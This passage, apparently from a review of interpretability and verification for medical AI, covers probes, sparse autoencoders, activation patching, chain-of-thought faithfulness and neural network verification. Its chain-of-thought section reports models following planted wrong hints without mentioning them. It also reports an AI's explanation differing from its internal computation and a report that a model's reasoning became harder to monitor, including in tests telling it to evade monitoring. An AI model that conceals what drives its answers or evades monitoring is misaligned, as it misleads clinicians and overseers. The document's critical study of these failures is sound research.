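The network may still not use that information. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that screens job applications, which may represent an applicant's gender without using it to score them. Similarly, most regions of an X-ray reveal which hospital it came from, so a probe could probably identify the hospital from the activity of almost any X-ray network, even if the network doesn't use it to make predictions.

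A network can still contain information that a probe fails to find. Fel and colleagues tried several methods of stopping a network from using the background in photographs of birds. Some of these methods removed the background information only in the form that a simple probe can read, and a more flexible probe still identified the background with an AUROC of 0.842.

A probe also needs labels, so it finds only what the researcher already thought of looking for.

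### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder does not need a list of concepts in advance. It is a second network that splits the activity of one layer into many features, few of them active at once, in the hope that each has one meaning. Its encoder turns the layer's activity $x$ into a longer list of feature strengths $c$, and its decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$c=\max(0,\;W_e x+b_e),\qquad \hat x=W_d\,c+b_d.$$

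Training adjusts the weights and constants of both parts to minimise

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\alpha\sum_j c_j.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the active features, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of that penalty.

Suppose an autoencoder has learned the three patterns in the table above, and a new X-ray produces an activity of 0.7 in both nodes. The autoencoder can rebuild this exactly from an ECG lead at strength 1, or from a drain and an enlarged heart at strength 0.7 each. The total strength is 1 for the lead and 1.4 for the drain and heart together, so training favours the lead. This will usually be correct if drains and enlarged hearts seldom occur together, but wrong for a patient with a faint drain and a slightly enlarged heart. Some newer autoencoders don't penalise total strength and instead keep only the strongest features,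 for example the top 64.

The features come without names, so experts or a language model label each one by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Labelers can disagree. Metzger and colleagues imagine a feature that responds to "chest pain", "ST segment" and "troponin", which one physician might label as a heart attack and another as unstable angina. Labels can also be wrong for medical text. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) found that a feature publicly labeled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" responded to heart valve replacements in hospital notes.

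Accurate reconstruction does not show that an autoencoder's features are meaningful. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on two image networks and, for comparison, on a network with random weights. The best autoencoder for the random network reconstructed 92% of the variation in its activity, compared with 84% for DINOv3, a trained general-purpose network. But the random network's features were much less useful for recognising anatomy, with an AUROC of at most 0.65.

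### Changing the internal activity

Probes and autoencoders show what information is present. To find out whether the network uses it, a researcher has to change the activity and see what happens to the output. The usual method, activation patching, is a counterfactual test inside the network:

1. Run the network on an X-ray with a drain and save the activity at one place, such as a layer.
2. Run it on an X-ray without a drain, but replace the activity at that place with the saved values.
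3. Let the later layers finish the calculation, and compare the output with that of an ordinary run.

If the predicted risk of a collapsed lung rises, the activity at that place affects the prediction. Other differences between the two X-rays could also cause the rise, so the best pairs differ only in the drain. Ablation is a simpler version that sets the activity to zero.

*Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) applies patching to a language model that writes short stories about invented patients. Replacing the activity in a single middle layer consistently changed the patient's gender. Race was harder to change because the model represented it across several words and layers.

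A study of chest X-rays shows how hard it can be to interpret an ablation that has no effect. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) examined ViT-Base/16, a vision transformer with 144 attention heads. On 123 of 200 X-rays, one head gave the top left corner, where hospitals often print text, more than twice as much weight as the centre. When they painted over that corner with realistic tissue, the head's attention to the lungs rose by an average of 52% in those 123 X-rays but not in the others.

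Muhumuza and Kalenzi then switched off the head in a version of the network that diagnoses chest diseases. This changed 4.9% of the predictions for the affected X-rays and 5.2% for the rest. Also switching off two other suspicious heads changed 9.8% and 11.7%, respectively. They infer that other parts of the network carry the same information, and conclude that an internal audit can detect things that behavioural testing cannot.

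The results are equally consistent with a classifier that does not use the text. The head already favoured the corner when the network had been trained only on general photographs, so it may just respond to high contrast. Painting over the text and comparing the diagnoses before and after would be a more direct test, and it would work even if several heads carried the information.

### Shortcuts found in image networks

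Autoencoders have found plausible shortcuts in several medical networks. In *Mammo-SAE*, Nakka (2025) reports that some features of a mammogram network often matched the marked lesions, while others reflected confounding factors. In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) found that autoencoder features of a chest X-ray network came closer to having one meaning each than the network's own nodes did. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) applies the method to MAIRA-2, which drafts radiology reports, and alters its features to see how the reports change.

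Wesp and colleagues studied a larger set of 909,873 CT and MRI images. They report that ten features recover 87.8% of the performance of BiomedParse, a biomedical image network. BiomedParse had an AUROC of 0.907 for recognising anatomy, so ten features gave about 0.80. This is less impressive than it sounds, because random guessing, with an AUROC of 0.5, would recover 55% by the same measure. The images also showed only normal anatomy, and no clinician checked the labels, so the study provides little evidence about whether such features would expose a bad diagnosis.

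Fel and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire then repaired a shortcut. They chose 1,152 chest X-rays in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and nobody else did, and trained a simple classifier on the output of RAD-DINO, an existing X-ray network. They tested it on 100 patients, 25 for each combination of collapsed lung and drain. Its accuracy was only 33.3% on the worst combination.

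To find the shortcut, the researchers trained an autoencoder that splits RAD-DINO's 768 output numbers into 12,288 features, with 64 active at once. They took the 120 features that best separated patients with a collapsed lung from the others, and used a language model to flag those that were not evidence of the disease. It flagged drains, but also ECG leads, printed text and image borders, without instructions to look for any of these in particular. The researchers then retrained the classifier with a penalty for relying on the internal patterns these features identified.

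Several of the repaired classifiers matched or beat one trained on balanced data, in which drains did not predict the disease. But the balanced classifier was right only 56.0% of the time in its worst group, little better than chance, and each group had 25 patients, so a single patient shifts a group's accuracy by four percentage points. The repair also depended on knowing about drains, because the researchers used X-rays balanced for drains to build the patterns and chose the settings by accuracy across the four groups. A hospital that did not suspect drains could have found the features, but could not have repeated the repair in this form.

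### A race feature in hospital notes

Ahsan and Wallace used autoencoders to look for racial bias in two sizes of Gemma 2, a language model from Google. They ran hospital discharge summaries through the model and searched for the feature that best predicted whether a patient was Black or white. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. This feature responded to "African American" and to conditions that are more common among Black patients, but also to cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

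To test whether the feature could affect the model's answers, they then strengthened it and asked the model, based on summaries of 500 hospital stays, whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for white patients changed that share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. None of the model's written explanations gave race as a reason.

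This shows that the feature can change an answer, but not how much it matters for an ordinary note, because the signal was artificially strong. Removing the feature tests this better. When the smaller model wrote stories about invented patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of the patients were Black, and removing the feature reduced this to 46%.

On more realistic tasks, such as judging from a note whether a patient was at risk of a condition, removing every race-related feature that Ahsan and Wallace had identified changed the model's preference for "yes" or "no" by less than 3%. Yet the models gave different scores to notes identical except for the patient's stated race. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the difference in four of five tasks. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in long notes the model spreads information about race more widely and mixes it with clinical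 concepts. If so, a tester could remove all the features labelled "race" and leave most of the bias in place.

### A blood test for Alzheimer's disease

In January 2026, Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* described an attempt to turn a network's internal features into a readable model. The network, Pleiades, comes from the company Prima Mente and has seven billion parameters. It analyses DNA fragments that dying cells release into the blood, including their methylation, a pattern of chemical marks that helps control genes. Prima Mente used the network's output to train a classifier for Alzheimer's disease on blood samples from 81 people in Oxford, about half of whom had the diagnosis.

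Researchers expected methylation to matter most, because earlier studies had linked it to the disease. Goodfire's team investigated in four steps:

1. They trained probes on Pleiades' last layer. The probes could read both the methylation and the length of a fragment, which showed that both were available to the classifier.
2. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and used gradients to estimate how much each feature influenced the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.
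3. They calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome. This gave 2,478 possible inputs for a new model.
4. They repeatedly resampled the 81 people, kept the 11 inputs that proved useful in at least 90% of the samples, and fitted a logistic regression.

They used 25 people from a separate study to test both the result and models built in the same way from methylation and from the types of cell the DNA came from.

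| Inputs | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The new model is much easier to check than Pleiades, because a doctor can read its 11 weights. But 25 people are too few to establish how well it works. The interval for fragment length runs from barely better than guessing to nearly perfect and overlaps widely with the other intervals. The claim that fragment length generalises better than methylation is therefore tentative. Goodfire sells interpretability, and both companies have a commercial interest in the result.

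The test supports the claim that fragment length helps to predict Alzheimer's disease. It is less direct evidence that Pleiades' classifier relies on fragment length, since a new model could succeed with an input that the original barely used. The evidence that the classifier does rely on it comes from the gradients in the second step, which have the same weaknesses as other attribution scores. Changing the fragment lengths in a patient's data and rerunning the original classifier would test this reliance directly.

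Even if the classifier does rely on fragment length, that feature could reflect an artefact of data collection, as Goodfire acknowledges. Suppose a clinic stored patients' blood for longer than healthy volunteers' blood, and DNA broke up during storage. Fragment length would then differ between the two groups for reasons unrelated to the brain. A second study with the same difference in storage would not expose the problem. The final model did no better than guessing on people with Parkinson's disease (AUROC 0.51), which suggests that it does not detect brain disease in general, but this does not rule out an artefact in the Alzheimer's samples. Researchers learned which measurement to investigate by reading the network, but they would need laboratory work to establish whether that measurement is sound.

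### Hazards that a language model failed to flag

If a network represents the right answer internally but gives the wrong one, someone who can read the representation might be able to correct the output. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this on 400 patient messages and case descriptions. Physicians had judged that 144 contained a hazard, such as a severe allergic reaction or a dangerous drug combination, and that 256 did not. Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose language model from Alibaba, flagged 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) and raised 40 false alarms. A probe on one of its layers separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

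Basu and colleagues conclude that the model has near-perfect knowledge of the hazards and often fails to act on it. They subtract 45.1% from 98.2% to get a gap of 53 percentage points, but the two numbers measure different things. The 98.2% is the probe's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks cases across all thresholds, while the 45.1% is the share of hazards that the model found with one way of answering.

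The study's figures allow a fairer comparison. The probe was right in 96.25% of cases, which means it made 15 errors. It therefore found between 90% and 100% of the 144 hazards, depending on how many of those errors were missed hazards. The 45% for Qwen is also too low, because the program that scored its answers looked for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed ones such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better list of phrases, Qwen's score rose to 73% of hazards found. The gap between the probe and Qwen is therefore about 17 to 27 percentage points.

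The probe may also have learned to recognise where a case came from. One physician wrote 200 of the cases for the study, and the other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes.

| Source | Hazards | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a physician | 132 | 68 |
| Real messages | 12 | 188 |

A classifier that recognised only the source would have an AUROC of 0.83. Basu and colleagues do not discuss this problem or report how well the probe did within each source. However, the probe must have used more than the source to do as well as it did overall. There are 36,864 pairs of one hazard and one harmless case, and an AUROC of 0.982 means that the probe ranked fewer than 700 of them wrongly. The physician wrote both cases in 8,976 of these pairs. Even if all the errors were among those, the probe ranked about 92% of them correctly.

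The probe may have relied on simple features of the text. Its AUROC was already 0.964 at the earliest layer, before most of the network's processing, so much of the difference between hazards and harmless cases can be detected from the wording, perhaps from single words such as "overdose". A probe can learn from physicians' labels which words signal danger, whether or not Qwen uses them that way. Its success is therefore weak evidence that Qwen had recognised a hazard and failed to report it.

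Basu and colleagues then tried four ways of changing internal activity to correct the missed hazards. One method requires a concept bottleneck, which Qwen lacks, so they tested it on Steerling-8B, a language model with 33,732 built-in medical concepts, and counted only the physician-written cases. The table shows the most favourable setting they highlight for each method.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Flagged hazards lost |
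|---|---|---|
| Changing concepts in a bottleneck | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Changing autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Truthfulness separator vector | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |

The changes to the concept bottleneck seem to have worked by disturbing the model in general. Setting random concepts to zero corrected 26 hazards and lost 29, similar to the result of setting the relevant ones to zero.

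The autoencoder's failure is weak evidence about autoencoders in general. On average, 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active for each piece of text, so it was hardly sparse, and features that are active so often are less likely to each have a single meaning. The autoencoder of Fel and colleagues had 64 active features out of 12,288. Basu and colleagues also trained theirs on only 62,662 examples of internal activity, whereas Metzger and colleagues describe training runs with tens of billions.

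The last two methods are nearly the same. Both calculate the average difference between the model's activity for flagged hazards and for missed ones, then add a multiple of that difference to the activity at one layer. "Patching" does this at layer 22 and the "truthfulness separator vector" at layer 23. At the standard strength, each method corrected as many misses as it introduced. The better results in the table come from making the change five or ten times as strong. The researchers calculated the difference from the same 144 hazards they used for testing, so the results may be worse on new patients.

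The scoring problem affects these counts too. With the better list of phrases, Qwen had missed only 39 hazards, so it had already flagged at least 40 of the 79 in the table. Basu and colleagues reply that the program scored answers the same way before and after the changes. But if a change only made Qwen write "call your doctor" instead of an equivalent phrase, the program would count it as a correction.

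The study gives good reason to doubt that hospitals can currently fix a language model's mistakes by adjusting its internal activity during use. To verify a model before use, a tester only has to find the fault, not fix it. Basu and colleagues suggest using a probe as a separate alarm that sends doubtful cases to a person. The probe would itself be a clinical prediction model, so it would need testing on patients from other sites.

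### Whether a large network has a short description

The AI Frontiers commentary argues that mechanistic interpretability rests on a mistaken assumption. The weights of the largest models take up terabytes, while an explanation that people can use has to fit in about a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what such a model does, a far smaller model should be able to do the same job. It quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton making a similar point, that programmers would have solved pedestrian recognition long ago if simple rules were enough.

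It also argues that a short explanation keeps the main patterns and drops the rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. This is a serious objection in medicine. A summary of a pneumonia network might correctly describe how it uses age, breathing rate and blood pressure, but leave out a pattern that affects only pregnant women.

The commentary's third argument is based on the field's record. In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind said they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority after disappointing results. In one test, autoencoders were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. In an earlier project, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model involved in one task, and those parts performed less well when the task's format changed slightly.

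The argument from size is weaker for a single clinical task than for a whole model. Pleiades has seven billion parameters, but its classifier for Alzheimer's disease may depend mostly on fragment length, a simple measurement that nobody had systematically tried for this disease. A larger test could show whether that explanation holds. The commentary itself recommends studying patterns of internal activity across many nodes instead of tracing individual ones, and probes do something similar.

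Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, accept that much of interpretability research has had little practical effect. They propose judging the research by whether a finding leads to a concrete decision outside the field, and whether anyone has validated it. A partial description of a network can meet this standard. The features for image borders and ECG leads covered a tiny part of what RAD-DINO represents, but they would be reason enough for a developer to test a classifier for those shortcuts before releasing it.

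Approving a network based on its features would require a much more complete account of its internal activity. The autoencoders that Wesp and colleagues trained on BiomedParse and DINOv3 left 6% to 35% of the variation in that activity unexplained. A shortcut could lie in the unexplained part, and someone who read every labelled feature would miss it.

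## Written reasoning from medical language models

When a doctor asks a language model for a diagnosis, it can also write out its reasoning in plain words before giving its answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. It seems much easier to check than internal activity, because a doctor only has to read it, and many developers treat it as an explanation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on the technique. Of the 35 about medical AI, 14 made central claims that depend on the chain of thought reflecting what the model computed.

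### How the text can affect the answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token from all the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Once it has written "the left calf is swollen", that sentence is part of the input for everything that follows. If $x$ is the patient's notes, $c$ the chain of thought and $y$ the answer, then

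$$c\sim P(c\mid x),\qquad y\sim P(y\mid x,c).$$

A model's answer can depend on both the patient's notes and its written reasoning. In a drug dose calculation, the model may write down an intermediate result and then use it, so the written reasoning helps produce the answer. For an easy diagnosis, the notes alone may determine the answer, without the written reasoning affecting it. Something in the notes may also decide the answer without appearing in the written reasoning.

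A model's written reasoning can also differ from the method it used. Barez and colleagues cite a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. Its internal activity combined ordinary addition with a memorised pattern for numbers of about that size. When the researchers asked how it found the answer, its reply included only the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

### Testing the reasoning for one patient

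In an invented example, a hospital asks a language model to estimate a 34-year-old woman's risk of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. She has been breathless for two days, and her notes record a swollen left calf, a pulse of 115 and an oxygen level just below normal. A tester runs the model four times.

| What the tester changes | Reasoning before the answer | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The swollen calf and fast pulse suggest a clot. | 60% |
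| Adds to the notes: "The referring doctor suspects anxiety." | She is young and her oxygen level is nearly normal, so a panic attack is likely. | 15% |
| Adds to the notes: "She prefers morning appointments." | The swollen calf and fast pulse suggest a clot. | 60% |
| Edits the first run's reasoning and lets the model finish | Neither calf is swollen, but the fast pulse suggests a clot. | 60% |

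The second run is a hint test. The referring doctor's opinion lowered the model's risk estimate from 60% to 15%, but the written reasoning does not mention it. The third run is a control, which shows that adding a sentence does not by itself have this effect. Models choose tokens partly at random, so a real test would repeat each run many times. It would also cover many patients, and the tester would count how often the reasoning mentioned the hint in cases where the hint changed the answer.

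The fourth run tests whether the answer depends on a written step. The risk did not change, but the notes still record the swollen calf, so the model may have ignored the false statement and relied on the notes. A change would also have been hard to interpret. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), which studies models that read medical images, points out that a model may defer to the text it receives, whether or not its own reasoning works that way.

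### Hints that the text leaves out

In the best-known hint test, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, general-knowledge and science questions with six kinds of hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that they found Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When further training made a model use hints more often, it still mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

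Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, so the low figures do not apply to every model. The rates also depend on how the answers are judged, since three automatic methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 answers.

Two studies from 2026 gave models medical exam questions with hints pointing to a wrong option. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) used 100 questions and added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B." *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) used 8,627 questions and checked for mentions of the hint in a subset of 1,153. The table gives their results for hints that named a wrong answer without evidence.

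| Study | Model | Chose the hinted wrong option | Visible answer mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afolabi and colleagues | Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 51% |
| Afolabi and colleagues | ChatGPT-5 | 74% | Almost never |
| Afolabi and colleagues | Gemini Pro 2.5 | 85% | Almost never |
| Linzmayer and Elhadad | R1-14B | 73% | 27% |
| Linzmayer and Elhadad | gpt-oss-120b | 62% | 7% |
| Linzmayer and Elhadad | GPT-5.4 | 49% | 13% |

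Developers train these models to do what users tell them, so it is not surprising that they follow the hint. Their failure to mention it matters more for verification. In the subset, GPT-5.4 did not mention the hint in 87% of its answers, and 61% of those answers gave the hinted option. In about 53% of cases, a doctor would therefore have read a wrong answer whose explanation gave no sign of the hint that prompted it.

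Linzmayer and Elhadad also gave the models invented clinical evidence for the wrong option. The models followed this evidence less often than a bare assertion (GPT-5.4 followed it 21% of the time) and mentioned it more often. An assertion attributed to an authority made GPT-5.4 choose the wrong option 71 percentage points more often, compared with only 4 points for one attributed to the patient. Hospital records can contain similar hints, for example when doctors copy a mistaken diagnosis from one note to the next until it looks like established history.

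More accurate models do not necessarily mention hints more often. *MedOmni-45°* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 1,804 medical questions with seven kinds of hint. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy without hints, 82.8%, but scored 20% to 30% for acknowledging hints. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, had the lowest accuracy, 78.2%, but scored up to 84% for acknowledgement. These scores are probably the percentage of changed answers for which the model acknowledged the hint. The published formula instead divides by all hinted questions, but QwQ-32B could then score 84% only if it changed its answer to follow at least 84% of the hints.

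### The hidden part of the reasoning

Reasoning models write a long reasoning trace and a shorter answer for the user. Linzmayer and Elhadad could read the traces of R1-14B and gpt-oss-120b, and 81% to 98% of those traces mentioned the hint. Young found a similar gap with a keyword search, which detected hints in about 87.5% of traces and 28.6% of answers. The companies that sell the most capable models usually withhold the full trace. A hospital that uses such a model therefore sees only the answer, which is more likely to leave out the hint.

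Even a trace that never mentions a hint can carry its influence. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 such traces from R1-14B, all ending in the hinted wrong answer, and tested them in three steps:

1. Cut the trace off at some point.
2. Attach the first part to the same question without the hint.
3. Let the model finish 30 times, and count how often it chooses the wrong option.

The model can no longer see the hint, so any remaining influence must come from the partial trace. The chance of the wrong answer typically reached 50% about a third of the way through the trace with invented evidence, and about 72% of the way through with a bare assertion. The later rise may partly reflect that any trace gets closer to its conclusion as it goes on. The researchers had no traces from unhinted questions for comparison, so they could not rule this out.

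Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. In the invented case, the referring doctor's opinion may have led the model to write about youth and panic attacks, and those sentences may then have lowered the model's risk estimate. The text would then accurately describe the last part of the process but omit the cause that a tester most needs to know about.

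A second model can look for such influence. Linzmayer and Elhadad had GPT-4.1 mini read each text and estimate whether something other than the clinical evidence had steered the answer. They set the threshold so that it falsely flagged 5% of answers to unhinted questions. It caught 46% of the steered answers from gpt-oss-120b's traces, and 78% after the researchers described typical signs of steering. It caught at most 32% from visible answers alone. The 78% may be too high for new cases because the researchers found the signs of steering in the same data they used for testing.

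Traces may become less useful for this purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and none of it concerns medical use.

### Whether the answer depends on the written steps

Afolabi and colleagues asked three models to give up to five steps for each answer, each with an exact quotation from the question. They then blanked out one quoted passage at a time and ran the model again. Only about 10% of these changes altered the answer. This suggests that models often cite facts they do not need, but the answer may also stay the same because another passage, such as "rigors" when "fever" is removed, is enough to support it. The test also removes facts only from the question, so it does not show whether the model uses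 the sentences it writes about them.

Blanking a passage harmed more answers than it helped, lowering the accuracy of all three models by 1 to 5 percentage points. The researchers also report that the rate of help was higher than the rate of harm, which they take as likely evidence of unfaithful reasoning. But they calculated the rate of help from only the questions a model had first got wrong, which for ChatGPT-5 were 8 of the 100.

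In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited both the questions and the written steps, changing a patient's age or sex, reversing a negation, or replacing a word such as "mild" with "severe". In 11 models with downloadable weights, 72.9% of these edits changed neither the answer nor the relevant part of the reasoning. For example, when they changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to ask about the chronic form, Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about the acute form and recommended the same drug.

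That percentage overstates the problem. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping it was usually reasonable. A good explanation also doesn't need to mention a patient's new age if age makes no difference. The mountain sickness text is a clearer fault, because it discusses a condition the question no longer asks about.

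Their other two results are stronger evidence that the written steps often don't determine the answer. Corrupting the steps or asking for the answer without any reasoning left accuracy almost unchanged. But the models still had the original question after the steps were corrupted, and most of the models were small by current standards. Many exam questions also require only a remembered fact, so the steps may matter more in a long dose calculation.

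Comparing the text with the network's internal activity would be more direct. The 2026 review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* found no clinical study that measures the difference between the two. Ahsan and Wallace's experiment comes close, because strengthening an internal race feature changed a model's answers while its explanations never mentioned race.

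### A sound argument and a true account

A doctor can check a written medical argument without knowing whether it reflects the model's actual reasoning. In the first run for the breathless patient, she can examine the calf, take the pulse, and decide whether these signs justify a scan. If they do, the argument for a scan is sound even if the model reached its answer in another way. In *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025), a senior endocrinologist checked a model's explanations against the clinical notes for a few patients. Some closely matched expert judgement, while others sounded plausible but put too much weight on weak or irrelevant signs.

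Such a check can miss what the argument leaves out. In the second run, every fact in the text is true, and the doctor would find the problem only by returning to the notes and seeing the swollen calf. The reasons in the first run also don't show why the risk is 60% and not 40%, so checking the number requires data on similar patients' outcomes. To study how well doctors judge these texts in practice, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* tested several formats with 101 radiologists.

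Barez and colleagues accept that a faithful chain of thought need not be sound, because the model itself may reason badly. If the model had written "I lowered the risk because the referring doctor suspects anxiety", a doctor would reject the reasoning, but a tester would have learned what was wrong with the model.

Predicting how the model will treat the next patient does require faithfulness. If the swollen calf really raised the first patient's risk, the model should give a lower risk to a similar patient with normal calves. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how well explanations support such predictions. They used 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets, three of them medical (heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer recurrence). The two cases in a pair differed in at most two features, such as age and type of chest pain. A model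 answered a yes-or-no question about the first case and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer for the second case, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provided:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}.$$

If explanations raise the accuracy of the predictions from 75% to 81%, the score is 0.06 / 0.25 = 24%. The 18 models tested scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also improved the predictions more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, so they contained some information specific to that model beyond a plausible argument for the answer.

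This is good evidence that the explanations are partly faithful. However, even the best achieved only slightly more than a third of the possible improvement. For 5% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, all five predictions were wrong despite the explanation. The results also combine medical cases with non-medical ones, such as predicting who will leave a job.

Asking a model where its answer would change is less reliable. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) gives the example of a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135, whom a model classifies as being at high risk of heart disease. A doctor might ask the model what would have to be different for it to predict low risk. In tests on tabular data, models usually gave a change that worked but was much larger than necessary. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models generally gave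 one too small to alter the prediction. The doctor would learn more by running the model again with blood pressures of 130, 120 and 110.

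## Mathematical proof that a network obeys a rule

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model obeys a stated rule for every input in a stated set. The set and the rule together are called a specification. Running a model at blood pressures of 130, 120 and 110 does not show what it predicts at 117, but a proof can cover 117 as well. A verifier is a program that searches for such proofs. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* describes this search as looking for a counterexample, an input in the set whose output breaks the rule. If the verifier shows that no counterexample exists, the rule holds for the whole set, including patients no hospital has seen yet.

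### One proof and one refutation

The invented X-ray network from the discussion of heat maps is small enough to verify by hand. Its inputs are the density of a shadow, $a$, and a scanner mark, $m$, and its score is

$$f(a,m)=1-\max(0,\;1-a-2m).$$

One rule is that the score must stay between 0.7 and 0.9 when there is no scanner mark and the shadow's density, $a$, is between 0.7 and 0.9. With $m=0$, the expression inside the brackets is $1-a$, which lies between 0.1 and 0.3. Because this is positive, the maximum leaves it unchanged, and the score is $1-(1-a)=a$, which is between 0.7 and 0.9. The proof covers every density in that range, including those that a test on a million X-rays would miss.

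The network breaks the rule that the mark never moves the score by more than 0.1. With no shadow, the score is $1-\max(0,1)=0$ without the mark and $1-\max(0,-1)=1$ with it. One counterexample is enough to refute the rule, and anyone can confirm this one by running the network twice.

### Bound propagation

Real networks have too many nodes for this kind of reasoning by hand. Bound propagation calculates a range for each node's value from the ranges of the nodes before it. The final range provably contains every output the network can produce. If the whole range obeys the rule, the rule is proved. If part of the range breaks the rule, this method cannot show whether the network does, because the range may also contain values that the network never produces.

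Ranges become too wide because they do not record which numbers depend on each other. Suppose two nodes each hold a copy of the shadow's density, between 0.7 and 0.9, and a third node subtracts one from the other. The calculated range runs from 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 to 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, but the true result is always 0 because the two copies are equal. Over many layers, such errors can grow until the final range is useless.

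Linear bounds reduce the problem by describing each node with a formula in the original inputs. The third node then becomes $a-a=0$. The threshold function $\max(0,z)$ has a bend at zero, so no single straight line describes it exactly. But if $z$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, two lines enclose it:

$$\lambda z\;\le\;\max(0,z)\;\le\;\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l},$$

where the verifier can choose any slope $\lambda$ from 0 to 1.

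Another small network computes the score $\max(0,a-0.75)-\max(0,a-0.85)$. As the shadow value $a$ increases from 0.7 to 0.9, the score stays at 0 until $a=0.75$, rises to 0.1 at $a=0.85$, and then stays there. A verifier has to prove that the score never exceeds 0.1.

| Method | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| Linear bounds with the best slopes | −0.0125 | 0.1125 |
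| Splitting into two cases | 0 | 0.1 |

For the highest score, the linear bounds are $0.75(a-0.7)$ for the first node and $0.75(a-0.85)$ for the second, which differ by 0.1125 for every $a$. This is close to the true maximum of 0.1 but does not prove the rule. Splitting the range of $a$ at 0.85 does prove it. If $a$ is at most 0.85, the second node is 0 and the first is at most 0.1. If $a$ is above 0.85, both nodes are positive and their difference is exactly 0.1.

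Each split can double the number of cases, so 30 undecided nodes could produce more than a billion. Katz and colleagues, who introduced an early verifier in *Reluplex* (2017), proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds one, or rules one out, for every network. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Wurm (2026) shows in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that checking whether an output always rises with an input is equally hard in the worst case. Many real networks are easier to verify than the worst case, so researchers try to make verifiers faster in practice.

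### What verifiers can handle

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 verifiers did on 3,373 main-track problems, each with a time limit. The networks varied widely in size. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with splitting, solved 3,164 problems (94%), proving that the network obeyed the rule in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

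| Task | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 |
| Classifying messages to chatbots | 4,000 | 30 |
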